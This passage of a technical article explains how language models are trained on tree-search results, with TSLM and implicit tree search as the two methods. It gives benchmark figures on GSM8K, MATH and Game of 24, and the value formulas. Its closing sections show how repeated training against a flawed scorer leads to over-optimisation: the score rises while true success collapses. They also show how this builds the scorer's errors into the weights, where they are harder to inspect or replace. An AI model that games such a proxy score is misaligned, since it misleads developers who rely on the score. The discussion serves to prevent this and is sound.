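| Grids up to 20 × 20 | 33.0% | 81.1% | 91.5% | 42.7% |
| PrOntoQA | 99.7% | 97.5% | 100% | 100% |
| GSM8K | 55.8% | 55.9% | 61.6% | 62.3% |

The third column is the most informative comparison for TSLM, because its models also learned from failed branches. On GSM8K, adding the failures to one long text made almost no difference, while giving each branch its own context added nearly six points. Kim and colleagues also tested reinforcement learning, but it scored 24% on the smaller grids, far below simple imitation. That suggests the baseline was working poorly, so the experiment is weak evidence of how TSLM compares with successful reinforcement learning. The paper's conclusion gives different figures for larger grids, 76.5% for TSLM and 26% for Tree of Thoughts.

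TSLM can also detect when a puzzle has no solution. On 100 impossible Game of 24 puzzles, it ended the search without an answer 97 times, while the other trained models almost always gave a false solution.

On GSM8K, TSLM took less time than both Tree of Thoughts and the model that writes its whole search as one text. It can also examine more branches when there is time. The share of problems for which at least one examined ending was correct then rose to 67.2%, and to 71.1% with ten options per step instead of five. A user would still need a way to pick the correct ending.

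The savings require more compute during training, and the amount grows with the average size of the trees. Training also requires good trees. Llama 3 8B produced poor ones for GSM8K, so Kim and colleagues used its instruction-tuned version. The problems must have solutions that a program can check, which excludes most creative writing and conversation.

### A second language model in place of the value network

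Visit counts from MCTS make coarse training targets. With four simulations, each token's share of the visits has to be a multiple of 25%, and most of the vocabulary gets no visits at all. Chen, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models as Implicit Tree Search*, instead use the exact distribution that the visit shares approximate:

π(a) = λ p(a | s) / (α − Q(s, a))

Here p, Q and λ mean the same as in the MCTS formulas, and α is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. In the small tree after four simulations, Q is 0.5 for A and 1 for B, λ is 1/3, and α is 1.19, which gives probabilities of 29% for A and 71% for B.

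Finding α requires a numerical search at every node, which is impractical for text. Chen and colleagues therefore train a second language model to approximate π. Rearranging the formula gives

Q(s, a) = α − λ p(a | s) / π(a)

All tokens at a node share the same α, so the two models' probabilities are enough to compare the tokens' values. The ratio p/π is 2.06 for A and 0.56 for B. Multiplying the difference of 1.5 by 1/3 gives 0.5, so B's value is 0.5 higher than A's. The pair of language models can therefore replace the value network.

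Training starts from pairs of preferred and rejected responses. For mathematics, Chen and colleagues pair a correct solution with a solution to a different problem. They train one model with a version of DPO and a second model to approximate the search distribution. The second model then writes new responses, both models rank them, and the highest-ranked pairs go into the first model's training data. The experiments used five rounds of this loop.

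The second model also guides decoding, where the gains are in accuracy rather than speed. With Llama 2 7B on GSM8K, the method scored 53.2% and MCTS scored 51.9%, both using 561 tokens per problem. With about 1,300 test problems, each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so this difference could be due to chance. On the Game of 24, the method scored 67.6% with 380 tokens, and MCTS scored 63.3% with 412. When both methods could consider up to 50 steps at each node, they were almost tied, at 75.0% and 74.5%.

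The results on MATH are stronger. With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy was 36.1% for greedy decoding, 36.0% for MCTS and 39.8% for implicit tree search. The search is "implicit" in that a second language model replaces the visit counts. When this second model had only 8 billion parameters, accuracy was still 37.9%. But the method needs memory for both models, and a variant that adapts to the test problems takes an extra half hour to an hour before it starts.

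### What training gives up

With a separate scorer, a developer can record the score of every branch, test the scorer on known examples, or replace it without changing the base model. Training the model on the search results builds the scorer's preferences into the model's weights, where they are harder to inspect or replace.

TSLM leaves developers part of this control. They can read the markers and decide how many branches to explore. But the same model writes and evaluates the steps, so replacing the evaluator means retraining the model or adding an outside scorer. With implicit tree search, a developer can compare the two models' probabilities, but neither model is an independent check on the other.

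### How scoring errors enter the weights

Repeated training can turn a safe amount of search into over-optimisation. In the small tree with the overrated text B-b2, best-of-3 gave the highest true success rate. Suppose a developer runs best-of-3 many times, trains the model to reproduce the distribution of results exactly, and repeats the loop with the same scorer. After one round, running best-of-3 on the trained model is equivalent to running best-of-9 on the original. After r rounds, a single sample from the trained model is equivalent to best-of-3ʳ from the original.

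| Rounds of training | Average score | True success rate | Probability of B-b2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74 | 66% | 4% |
| 1 | 1.09 | 86% | 12% |
| 2 | 1.31 | 69% | 31% |
| 3 | 1.67 | 33% | 67% |
| 4 | 1.96 | 4% | 96% |

The score rises in every round, so it can't be used to detect the decline. Real training doesn't copy its data perfectly, and it may also spread an error to other texts. For example, if the scorer overrates confident phrasing, the model may learn to write confidently on subjects the training problems didn't cover.

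An exact check at the labelling step would remove B-b2 before training. Some tasks allow such a check because they have known answers or unit tests. Chen and colleagues' loop is more exposed to scoring errors, because the models that learn from the new pairs also rank them. An independent test after each round can reveal the decline in time for the developer to stop training. If the developer finds the error later, replacing the scorer won't repair the model, so it helps to keep a copy of the weights from before each round.
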